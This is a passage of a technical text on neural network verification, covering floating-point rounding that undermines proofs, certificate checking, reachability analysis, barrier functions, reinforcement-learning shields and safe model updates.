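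The failure is harder to notice when one class dominates. If 95% of the images in a test set show an empty road, a network that always outputs "empty" has a certified accuracy of 95%. Computing certified accuracy separately for each class reveals the failure, because the network's certified accuracy on pedestrians is zero.

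## Checking that the proof holds for the deployed network

The proofs described so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. A deployed network is a program that approximates this function with numbers of limited precision, so it can violate a property that the function satisfies.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a binary version of scientific notation with about seven significant decimal digits. After each operation, the processor rounds the result to a number that the format can represent. The format includes 16,777,216, which is $2^{24}$, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. The sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 therefore depends on the order of addition:

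$$(16{,}777{,}216 + 1) - 16{,}777{,}216 = 0$$

$$(16{,}777{,}216 - 16{,}777{,}216) + 1 = 1$$

On the first line, the processor rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216, so the 1 disappears. In 64-bit arithmetic both lines give 1, but the first line loses the 1 in the same way if $2^{53}$ replaces 16,777,216.

A single unit in a network may add up thousands of terms. The order in which it adds them depends on the software library, the processor and how many inputs the program handles at once. Graphics processors divide a sum among many small processors and may combine the partial sums differently from one run to the next. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that an ONNX file, the usual input to a verifier, leaves out these details.

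They also give an example in which rounding breaks a property of a single activation function. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, $x/(|x|+1)$, never decreases as $x$ rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 at 15 but about 0.93749994 at 15.000003, so a proof that the formula never decreases doesn't hold for the program.

### Proofs that failed when the network ran

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can invalidate verified results. They trained one classifier on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and took from each dataset 32 images for which the complete verifier MIPVerify had proved local robustness. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just prove robustness, then searched within the permitted distance for an image that the running network classified differently. They repeated the search for five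 ways of computing the network's convolutions (layers that apply the same small grid of weights all over an image), and it succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The method with the largest rounding errors, which is also a fast one, accounted for 32 of these successes.

Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of proving robustness at a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999. They point out that nobody has shown how large the verifier's error can be, so nobody knows how large a margin is needed.

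In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program could produce. To test verifiers for practical soundness, they altered an MNIST classifier so that differences in rounding switched it between its normal answers and wrong ones. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a graphics processor, classified 98.11% correctly when given ten images at a time and 0.11% when given one at a time.

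Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, in ten set-ups on 100 images. Every set-up missed the hidden behaviour in the version that depended on precision and in one of the three versions that depended on the order of addition, so none was practically sound. The order-dependent version that every set-up missed never misbehaved in the eight software and hardware environments the team tried, but it would misbehave under some permissible orders.

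These networks were built to deceive, and ordinary ones behave much better. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a formally verified program that certifies robustness from Lipschitz constants and makes no rounding errors of its own. For three ordinary image classifiers, a search found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less. It found none for any test image at the distances people normally use. Murray then altered the weights to make rounding errors about a million times larger. After this change, 24 of 9,549 certificates were false on MNIST, and 370 (7.9%) were false on CIFAR-10. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not have raised suspicion.

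Rounding is therefore a small risk for a company that verifies its own 32-bit network and finds wide margins, but a serious one if the company accepts a stranger's network because it passed verification.

### Checking counterexamples

Rounding also makes it hard to say whether a counterexample is real. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the specified conditions by a small tolerance. The 2026 organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input, because it changes the problem. For example, the network $f(x) = \max(0, 2x+1)$ has a maximum output of 3 when $x$ lies between 0 and 1, so the property that its output stays below 3.00005 on that range is true. But with an input tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit $x = 1.0001$, where the output is 3.0002, and receive credit for refuting a property that another tool had correctly proved.

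Under the new rule, the input must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files, and check the output. If the output violates the property, the counterexample is valid and counts against any tool that reported a proof. If the output misses a violation by at most $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't use the result to mark another tool's proof wrong. In the example, $x = 1$ would be treated this way, because its output is 0.00005 below the limit.

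The output tolerance keeps tools from losing points for adding numbers in a different order from ONNX Runtime, but it also means that two contradictory answers can both earn full points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since ONNX Runtime also rounds and its output isn't exact. An engineer can do an easier test by running the counterexample on the deployed system.

### Rounding outwards and adding a margin

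A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting interval always contains the exact real-number output, and it also contains the deployed program's output if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the program.

If the deployed program adds numbers in a different order from the verifier, the verifier's interval can miss the program's output, even with outward rounding. Suppose the verifier computes $(1 + 1) + 16{,}777{,}216$. Each step is exact in 32-bit arithmetic, so the interval contains only 16,777,218. A program that starts with the large number rounds away each 1 and outputs 16,777,216. Covering every order would require finding the ones that give the smallest and largest results, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

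According to Murray, many leading tools, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, assume real arithmetic both for the network and for their own calculations.

Murray's method instead adds an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz test, which requires the top class's lead $m$ to exceed the Lipschitz constant $K$ times the distance $\delta$. If $E$ bounds the total effect of rounding anywhere within that distance, the condition becomes

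$$m > K\delta + E.$$

On MNIST, the share of test images both certified and correctly classified fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though using measurements from a 64-bit run of the network raised it to 27.52%. The drop was larger on CIFAR-10 because its inputs are large compared with the distance certified, so rounding errors take up more of the margin. Network size did not cause the difference, since a network with the same architecture lost less than a percentage point on handwritten characters. The method certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

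The proof assistant Rocq has checked Murray's theory, but the Python program that applies it has not been proved correct. The theory also assumes that the processor follows the standard rounding rules, but some accelerators and fused operations do not.

### Verifying the computation that actually runs

Engineers can also make the deployed computation simple enough to verify exactly. Integers add up to the same total in any order, as long as no result exceeds the largest number the processor can store. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, a form of quantisation, so that the program can round away all numerical error. The engineer must then verify the quantised network, since a proof about the original doesn't apply to it. Quantised networks can still be hard to verify, as the traffic-sign benchmark in VNN-COMP illustrates.

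An engineer who needs floating-point numbers can fix the order of operations, and a verifier that follows the same order can then use outward rounding soundly. Fixing the order gives up some of the freedom to reorder operations that makes graphics processors fast. *TAO* (2025) notes that software libraries for reproducible results are considerably slower and take considerable engineering work. The guarantee also no longer holds if an update to the library changes the order.

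Verifying the program's source code would cover these details, but current tools are not ready. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code in C, with known answers and at most 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools were right on 11%, wrong on 3% and reached no answer on the rest. Even a correct answer would rely on the compiler, the processor and the library that computes functions such as tanh.

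### Certificates that a small program can check

Verifiers are large programs, and they have bugs. Anyone can run the network on a counterexample to check it without trusting the verifier. For a proof, the verifier can supply a certificate, a record that a much smaller program can check.

The two-ReLU network from the section on bounds shows what a certificate contains. In the case where both ReLUs are active, $y = 2x_1$. A counterexample to $y \le 2.5$ would have to satisfy

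$$y = 2x_1, \qquad x_1 \le 1, \qquad y > 2.5.$$

Doubling the second condition and combining it with the first gives $y \le 2$, which contradicts the third. The certificate for this case is the list of multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions is contradictory. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm the contradiction, then confirm that the cases together cover every input. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers or chose the splits.

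Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, built a proof checker for Marabou because they judged that verifying Marabou itself would be nearly infeasible. Their checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved its core correct, though not yet the whole program. It does not scale as well as an earlier C++ checker that had not been proved correct.

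Certificates can be very long. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shortened them by 37% to 82% by removing facts that the proof never uses. This cut checking time by 30% to 88% but added 7% to 20% to verification time.

A valid certificate still depends on the network and property being translated correctly into conditions, and those conditions describe real-number arithmetic. The certificate therefore protects against a faulty verifier but not against rounding in the deployed network. Some workflows do not use certificates yet. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how the property language Vehicle passes results about a network to a theorem prover for a proof about a whole machine. The theorem prover has to use those results without checking them.

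### Networks defined in Lean

Errors can also enter when software converts a trained network into the file that a verifier reads. If the conversion changes how a layer pads the edges of an image, the verifier may correctly prove a property of the wrong network. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining the network inside Lean, a programming language and proof checker. The same definition is used to run the network, compute bounds and check certificates. The definition can use real numbers, intervals or an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic.

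This precision makes computation much slower. One stage of an experiment with a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds under the exact 32-bit model and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. On 30 MNIST problems, the Lean checker confirmed 6 properties, while an outside program reported proofs of 13 that Lean had not checked. Even the 6 confirmed results relied on Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which its proof checker cannot reason about.

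TorchLean can run networks on graphics processors, but George and colleagues don't claim to have verified the code that does so. They list as assumptions that this code matches the Lean definition and that the hardware behaves correctly. These assumptions remain unproven, but engineers can see exactly what to test.

### Proofs about the verifier itself

Ordinary testing finds many faults in verification software. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, led to fifty bug fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs.

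VERAPAK is a verifier that divides a box of inputs into smaller boxes until it can reach a result for each one. A mistake in the division could leave a gap where counterexamples go unnoticed. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) modeled this procedure in Dafny, a language for verified programs. They proved that the smaller boxes fill the original without overlapping and that the process eventually stops. The model has about 100 lines of logic and 300 more to support the proof, and Dafny checks it in about two minutes.

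The proof assumes that the separate tools VERAPAK calls to settle each box are sound and that a sorting function works as documented. The proof also uses real numbers, whereas VERAPAK, a Python program, uses floating-point numbers. To compare the two, Davis and colleagues ran the Python code on 100,000 generated boxes and found no violations. But their test allowed for small rounding differences, so it could miss an equally small gap between two boxes.

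### Judging a claimed guarantee

Someone who receives a claim that a network is "formally verified" can ask the following questions:

1. What is the exact property, and which inputs does it cover? The input set should not be empty, and it should include the situations that matter in use.
2. Is the verified file the one in use? Retraining, compression or conversion after the proof produces a different network, and a change in how the system rescales its inputs can have the same effect.
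3. Does the proof assume real numbers, floating-point numbers or integers? If it assumes floating-point numbers, the claim should state the precision and the order of operations.
4. Does the deployed system keep to those assumptions? A new processor, library version or batch size can break them.
5. How wide is the margin compared with the possible rounding error? A property that barely holds deserves little confidence without a proof that accounts for rounding.
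6. Who supplied the weights? If the supplier could gain from deceiving the verifier, a real-number proof is not enough.
7. Has a separate program checked the result? If so, ask which parts of that checker are themselves proved.
8. What does the claim still take on trust? The list normally includes the translation of the property, the compiler, the mathematical libraries and the hardware. If a supplier says the list is empty, the supplier has probably not looked for these assumptions.

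## Constraining a controller while it acts and learns

Even a proof that holds on the real processor usually covers only one pass through the network. A controller runs many times a second, and each output affects the network's next input. To prove that a drone stays in the air, an engineer has to bound the combined behavior of the network and the drone over many passes.

### How errors build up in a loop

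Suppose a cart is at position $x$ and the controller moves it by $u = -x/2$ at every step. The next position is $x + u = x/2$, so a cart that starts between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. Interval arithmetic puts $x$ between −1 and 1 and $u$ between −½ and ½, adds the two ranges, and gives −1.5 to 1.5 for the next position. Each further step multiplies the range by 1.5, so after ten steps it runs from about −58 to 58. The range grows because interval arithmetic treats $u$ as independent of $x$, and the error compounds with each step.

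Reachability analysis computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the system could be in. Let $\pi(x)$ be the controller's action in state $x$, and let $f(x, u)$ be the state that follows when the action is $u$. Starting from the set of initial states $R_0$, the tool finds sets with

$$R_{k+1} \supseteq \{ f(x, \pi(x)) : x \in R_k \}.$$

If none of the sets up to step $T$ contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for $T$ steps. To slow the growth of the sets, tools describe the action as a function of the state rather than as a separate range. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with Taylor models (polynomials with an added error interval) of the machine's motion. If the sets are still too large, a tool can split the initial set and analyse each piece.

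A yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools did on 12 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Time span | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Car following a braking car | 5 s | proved |
| Cart steadied by a rotating weight, three controllers | 5 or 20 s | proved |
| Simple car driving to a target | 10 s | proved |
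| Vertical collision avoidance | 10 s | proved for the slowest descent, refuted for faster ones |
| Single pendulum | 1 s | proved |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 0.4 or 1 s | one proved, one refuted |
| Airplane | 2 s | refuted |
| Rotating rigid body | 3 s | proved |
| Four-rotor drone reaching a set height | 5 s | proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, two controllers | 6 s | proved |
| Cart balancing a pole | 10 s | proved only for a smaller initial set |
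| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | proved only for a smaller initial set |

The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, and most of the time spans are short. The pole-balancing controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds requires 500 passes through the network. The tool CORA produced a proof only after each side of the initial set was shrunk to 40% of its length, leaving about 2.6% of the volume. On the docking problem, CORA's simulations looked stable, but the set of reachable states it computed "explodes over time". *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of five tools on the same benchmarks. Since then, one tool has become much faster, but the set of solved problems has hardly changed.

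The training method also affects how long controllers take to verify. For the robot avoiding an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained in the ordinary way and 2.3 seconds for one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

The collision-avoidance benchmark tests whether following a system's advice keeps aircraft apart, a question Katz and colleagues left open for ACAS Xu. It uses a related system that advises on climbing and descending. The advised aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other, descending, and must be more than 100 feet away vertically at each of the next ten seconds. The tools checked two simplified cases, in which the pilot always chooses either the middle or the worst of the permitted accelerations. With the worst choice, the separation requirement held for a descent of 19.5 feet per second and failed for the three faster descents.

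At the fastest descent rate, 28.5 feet per second, no network could have satisfied the property. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is a third of gravity. Even if the pilot applies it immediately, an aircraft that starts 133 feet above the intruder is only 97 feet above it after two seconds. The two aircraft are then still 23 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so they have not collided, and the property is stricter than safety requires.

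### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A reachability proof for five seconds leaves the sixth second open. A barrier function can prove safety for all time with a check of one step. It is a function $h$ of the state with three properties:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h(x) &\ge 0 && \text{for every initial state } x,\\
h(x) &< 0 && \text{for every forbidden state } x,\\
h(f(x, \pi(x))) &\ge 0 && \text{whenever } h(x) \ge 0.
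\end{aligned}
$$

The system starts in the region where $h$ is at least zero, the third condition keeps it there, and that region contains no forbidden states. For the cart, suppose positions below −1 or above 1 are forbidden. Then $h(x) = 1 - x^2$ works, because at the next step $h$ equals $1 - x^2/4$, which is positive for every allowed $x$. This proves that the cart stays safe, which interval arithmetic failed to do after one step.

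A control barrier function doesn't assume a particular controller. It requires that in every state with $h(x) \ge 0$ some action $u$ satisfies

$$h(f(x,u)) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

A filter can then let through any action that satisfies the inequality and correct the rest. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the system may use at most a tenth of its remaining margin in one step, so it slows down as it nears the edge.

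A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that a system settles at a target state $x^*$. It is a continuous function with

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(f(x,\pi(x))) < V(x) \quad \text{for } x \ne x^*.$$

For the cart, $V(x) = x^2$ falls to a quarter of its value at each step. Engineers can usually prove the decrease only in a limited region. The guarantee then covers starting states in a set $\{x : V(x) \le c\}$ that lies inside that region, because the system can't leave this set while $V$ is falling.

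Finding such functions by hand is hard. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the work of constructing a barrier function can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Engineers therefore often train a second network to serve as $h$ or $V$. Training reduces violations of the inequalities at sampled states but doesn't prove that the inequalities hold at the states in between. A verifier then combines the controller, the equations of motion and the second network into one function and tries to prove, for example, that $V(f(x,\pi(x))) - V(x)$ is negative throughout the region. If it finds a counterexample, the engineer adds that state to the training data and repeats the process.

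This difference shrinks to zero near the target, so the property barely holds there and is hard to prove. A common remedy is to leave out a small region around the target and prove only that the system enters it and stays there.

All these inequalities contain $f$, so the guarantee depends on $f$ correctly describing how the machine moves. If an inequality also contains $\pi$, its proof holds only for the controller's current weights.

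### Shields

In reinforcement learning, weights change constantly. The learner, or agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more reward. Early in training, it tries dangerous actions along with useful ones. A shield blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a forbidden state. The safety proof concerns the shield and the environment, so it holds however the agent's network changes.

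Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat the problem as a game in which the environment may respond in any way the model permits. For a finite model, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with all states that are not forbidden.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

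The remaining set $W$ contains exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe forever. In a state $s$ in $W$, the shield allows the actions

$$A(s) = \{ a : \text{every possible next state lies in } W \}.$$

There is always at least one, because otherwise step 2 would have removed $s$. The shield can give the agent this list before it chooses, or correct its choice afterwards.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the need to plan ahead with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. A car at speed $v$ that brakes at $a$ needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop. At 20 m/s on a dry road, braking at 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres. A shield that decides every 0.1 seconds can let the car hold its speed only when more than 42 metres remain, because the car covers 2 metres before the next decision and must still have at least 40 metres left when it starts braking.

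Suppose the same car can brake at only 2.5 m/s² on ice, so it needs 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The shield for dry road starts braking at 40 metres, and the car reaches the cliff at 14 m/s. A shield for ice is safe on both surfaces, but on a dry road it prevents the car from driving at 20 m/s between 40 and 80 metres from the edge, where the car could still stop in time. On a winding road where the driver can see only 40 metres ahead, the ice shield limits the car to about 14 m/s instead of 20, and the journey takes 41% longer.

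Many shields are fixed in this way. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automatically builds the model from a simulated environment and computes the shield once, before training starts. The proof does not apply to a real environment that differs from that model.

### Penalties and limits on expected cost

A simpler method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong. The penalty has to outweigh the gain from taking the risk. If a manoeuvre adds one unit of reward but causes a crash once in 10,000 tries, the penalty for a crash must exceed 10,000 units for the manoeuvre to lower the average reward. The agent also learns about the penalty by crashing.

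Constrained optimisation sets a limit instead of a price:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[\text{total reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{total cost}] \le d.$$

Many methods solve this with a penalty that rises automatically while the average cost is above $d$. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that these methods often work well but can't guarantee safety at any given time.

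The limit also applies only to an average. If each crash has a cost of 1 and $d$ is 0.001 per trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in a thousand meets the limit. Setting $d$ to zero would rule out crashes in theory, but the agent estimates the expected cost from the trips it has made, and after a few thousand trips it can't distinguish a zero risk from one in a million. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) used six existing methods to train simulated robots with a cost limit of zero, and several of the methods still broke the constraints regularly.

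### What a shield costs in reward and learning speed

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that an agent trained with a perfect shield, or safety filter, can eventually earn as much reward as the best policy that never violates the constraints. A perfect filter leaves every safe action alone, so the best safe policy behaves the same with the filter as without it. The filtered agent can't do better than that policy, because everything it does is also safe. The theorem assumes that the environment's behaviour never changes and that training starts in a safe state. It does not cover how quickly the agent learns.

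Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated wheeled robot. Before each action, their filter simulated that action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allowed the action if the robot could still stop safely. The filtered robot had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training. It learned substantially faster when the task was to drive fast around a circle inside walls, probably because it spent no time on moves that end in a crash. The difference was small when the task was to reach a goal among pillars, since the direct route was often clear. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, allowed some violations.

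Safety filters have a reputation for hurting performance, partly because engineers add them after training. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a small real drone with a filter added after training, and it followed its path poorly. A controller trained without the filter can also keep commanding moves that the filter blocks, which makes the motion jerky. When they trained the controller with the filter running and penalized each correction, the drone flew more smoothly and tracked the path better. However, a controller trained this way may come to rely on the filter and perform badly without it.

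How a shield corrects an action also matters. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacing an unsafe action with a random safe one, moving it to the nearest safe one, and offering the agent only safe actions. On a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each, all three methods prevented every violation, while unshielded agents still had some after their learning had levelled off. Random replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least, even though the nearest safe action changes the agent's choice less. The nearest safe action tends to lie on the edge of the allowed set, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step.

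These results come from simple tasks in which the researchers could compute a large safe set. Exact methods for continuous systems are practical only up to about four state variables according to Krasowski and colleagues, or six according to Oh and colleagues. Larger systems need approximations, and an approximation that never approves an unsafe action will usually reject some safe ones. Krasowski and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a car is only allowed to stand at the roadside forever.

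### Shields that adapt

A shield that measured the road's grip could allow 20 m/s on dry road and less on ice. Its guarantee would depend on how it handles measurement errors.

Suppose a car has braked ten times on some surface without skidding. The simplest estimate of the probability of a skid is zero, but a 95% confidence interval, calculated with the method that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, runs from zero to 31%. The upper end falls to 3.6% after 100 trials without a skid and to 0.04% after 10,000. Their shield assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals. It guarantees that the chance of violating the safety requirement stays below a chosen limit if the intervals contain the true probabilities, which holds with a confidence of, say, 95%.

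In three simulated environments, including a version of Pacman, they compared this shield with one built on simple estimates, using 10 to 20,000 samples per action in each state. The simple shield often exceeded the permitted risk with small or moderate samples. The cautious shield stayed within the limit but earned less reward until it had more data. In one version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes per run, so the theorem is stronger evidence for the guarantee than the experiment.

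This method learns about an unknown environment from samples taken in a simulator or earlier runs, and its guarantee assumes that the environment's probabilities don't change afterwards. Kwon and colleagues designed a shield for environments where friction, mass, gravity and other quantities that the agent can't observe do vary. A network trained beforehand supplies a set of basic motions, and the system fits a weighted sum of these to the robot's recent movements. The shield uses the fitted sum to predict where each candidate action would lead. It also keeps a safety margin, which widens when recent predictions have been poor. If no candidate passes the safety check, the shield takes the one with the best safety score.

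The tests of the shield added obstacles and used hidden quantities outside the training range. Combined with a training method that discourages unsafe actions, the shield balanced reward and safety better than six existing methods, even though those methods received the true hidden values. It added modest computing time. Friction and gravity varied between episodes but stayed fixed within each one, so the tests did not cover a surface that changes while the robot moves.

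The guarantee is also much weaker than that of a fixed shield with a correct model. If the prediction error exceeds the margin on at most a share $\delta$ of steps, the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ reflects how often the shield fails to find an action it can approve. Kwon and colleagues set $\delta$ to 2%. Even with $\bar\epsilon = 0$, that permits 20 violations in 1,000 steps, and with $\bar\epsilon = 0.05$ it permits 69. Nothing in the theorem keeps $\bar\epsilon$ small. The shield typically looks only one or two steps ahead, so unless its safety score already accounts for stopping distance, it can approve actions that lead to a state with no safe way out. Kwon and colleagues themselves warn of "false confidence" when conditions go beyond what the training data covered.

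Another approach keeps a firm guarantee by using a list of possible models. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer that is provably safe as long as one model on the list is correct at all times. In the braking example, the list would contain "dry" and "icy", and the shield would allow only actions that are safe under both until observations rule one out. Ruling out ice takes hard braking, because gentle driving reveals little about the grip available in an emergency. After the shield rules out ice, its guarantee holds only if the road stays dry.

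That assumption can fail even if the estimate is perfect. Suppose the car is driving at 20 m/s on dry road, 50 metres from the cliff. The shield for dry road permits this, but then the road turns to ice. An adaptive shield that detects the change at once requires 80 metres to stop, so even under full braking the car reaches the edge at 12 m/s. The car was already outside the safe set for ice before the shield could measure any ice. To keep the guarantee, the shield needs advance information about how conditions can change, such as from a sensor that reliably reports the road's grip 80 metres ahead. Without it, the car has to drive as if the road could turn to ice at any moment, just as it would under the fixed shield for ice.

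## Deciding whether an update may replace a verified network

Unlike a shield's proof, a proof about the network itself covers only one set of weights. For example, the output of $f(x) = \max(0, 2x + 1)$ is at most 3 when $x$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose we have proved that it never exceeds 3.2 on that range. Retraining might change the 2 to 2.1, which preserves the property, or to 2.3, which lets the output reach 3.3, and the old proof covers neither network.

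Retraining a network to fix one fault, as Katz and colleagues planned after property 8 failed, means proving every other property again. An update gate is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change to a network. It can verify the new network, check that the weights have stayed within a region certified in advance, or rely on tests.

### Reusing an earlier proof

Verifying again after an update is the safest choice, but often the slowest. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reduces the work by saving and reusing the cases into which branch and bound divided the old problem.

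The proof that $y \le 2.5$ for the two-ReLU network required computing five bounds. Two of them, for the whole input set and for $z_1 \ge 0$, were too loose to prove the property, so the verifier had to split those cases further. Suppose an update changes the first ReLU's input from $x_1 + x_2$ to $x_1 + 1.1x_2$. A verifier that starts from the old splits can skip those two bounds and compute only the bounds for the three final cases. These are 2, 2.1 and 2.1, so the property still holds.

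The verifier has to bound the final cases again because the old conclusions may be false for the new weights. If the update had produced $x_1 + 1.6x_2$, the input $(1, 1)$ would give $y = 2.6$, which is a counterexample in a case that the old proof had verified.

Ugare and colleagues' tool, IVAN, also drops splits that helped little in the old proof and tries the most useful ones first. It was on average 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu. A later tool, Olive, starts with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested it on 1,445 problems in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN when a counterexample existed and about as fast when the property held.

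*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups for a different task, checking several related properties of one unchanged network. The method reuses learned conflicts, the ruled-out sign patterns that NeuralSAT also stores. Reusing them made a search for the largest robust distance 1.35 times as fast and a set of Lyapunov proofs for a docking spacecraft 1.92 times as fast. The conflicts remain valid only if the network is the same and the new query is at least as strict as the old one, so a verifier must discard them when the weights change.

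Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied templates, which are boxes of hidden-layer values from which a verifier has already proved the property. If a new query's values fit inside the box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Suppose the template sits after the second of seven layers, and making and checking templates adds 10% to the work. If 60% of queries fit, the total time falls by about a third. If only 10% fit, it rises by 3%. Das and colleagues found that the share of queries that fit varies widely between networks and training methods. Their tool estimates this share first and skips templates when they are unlikely to help. The tool was 1.13 times as fast as the earlier reuse method.

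For changed weights, the gains are useful but modest. If the 2.4-fold speedup applied to the 227 hours that Kaulen and colleagues needed for one CIFAR-10 network, verifying each update would still take about 95 hours. According to *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026), much of an old proof may stay approximately valid after light retraining, but the verifier has to widen the old bounds or check them again. If the network's structure changes, the old proof may be useless.

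An engineer can also verify a bound on the difference between the old and new networks' outputs. If the old output never exceeds 3 and the new output is always within 0.1 of it, the new output never exceeds 3.1. *Revisiting Differential Verification* develops this approach for networks that engineers prune and retrain before deployment. The approach still requires a new proof for each update.

### How far the weights can move

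A Lipschitz constant for the weights lets the gate avoid a new proof. Let $\theta_0$ be the verified weights, and let $m$ be the margin, the smallest amount by which the network satisfies the property on any allowed input. Suppose that changing the weights to $\theta$ can reduce this margin by at most $L\|\theta - \theta_0\|$. The property then still holds if

$$m - L\|\theta - \theta_0\| > 0, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \|\theta - \theta_0\| < r = \frac{m}{L}.$$

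With a margin of 0.2 and a constant of 50, the radius $r$ is 0.004. The norm is Euclidean, so if all the weights in a million-weight network change by the same amount, each must change by less than 0.000004. Checking an update takes one subtraction per weight and a sum of squares.

The constant has to hold throughout the region, so it is harder to find than a slope at $\theta_0$. In a network with several layers, the effect of one weight depends on the weights in later layers, which may change too.

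A ball also excludes many harmless updates. For $f(x) = \max(0, wx + b)$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, the constant is $\sqrt{2}$, so a margin of 0.2 gives a radius of about 0.14. The network $\max(0, x + 1)$ never exceeds 2, but its weights are a distance of 1 from the original weights, so the gate would reject it. A box excludes fewer of them here, because every network with $w \le 2.1$ and $b \le 1.1$ satisfies the property.

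### Certifying a region of weights

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) searches for large boxes of this kind. The method gives each weight an interval and uses interval arithmetic to bound the network's performance for every combination of weights in the box. An optimiser widens the intervals while keeping the bound above a required level, and a final calculation certifies the box. During later training, the program moves any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest end, so the guarantee holds whatever the new data or training method. If the network must preserve its performance on several tasks, its weights have to stay where the boxes for those tasks overlap.

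The property in their experiments is accuracy on an earlier task, measured on a sample of examples. Unlike local robustness, it does not cover every input in a region. Sampling also adds uncertainty, so with 1,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy is about 3.9 percentage points below the certified accuracy on the sample.

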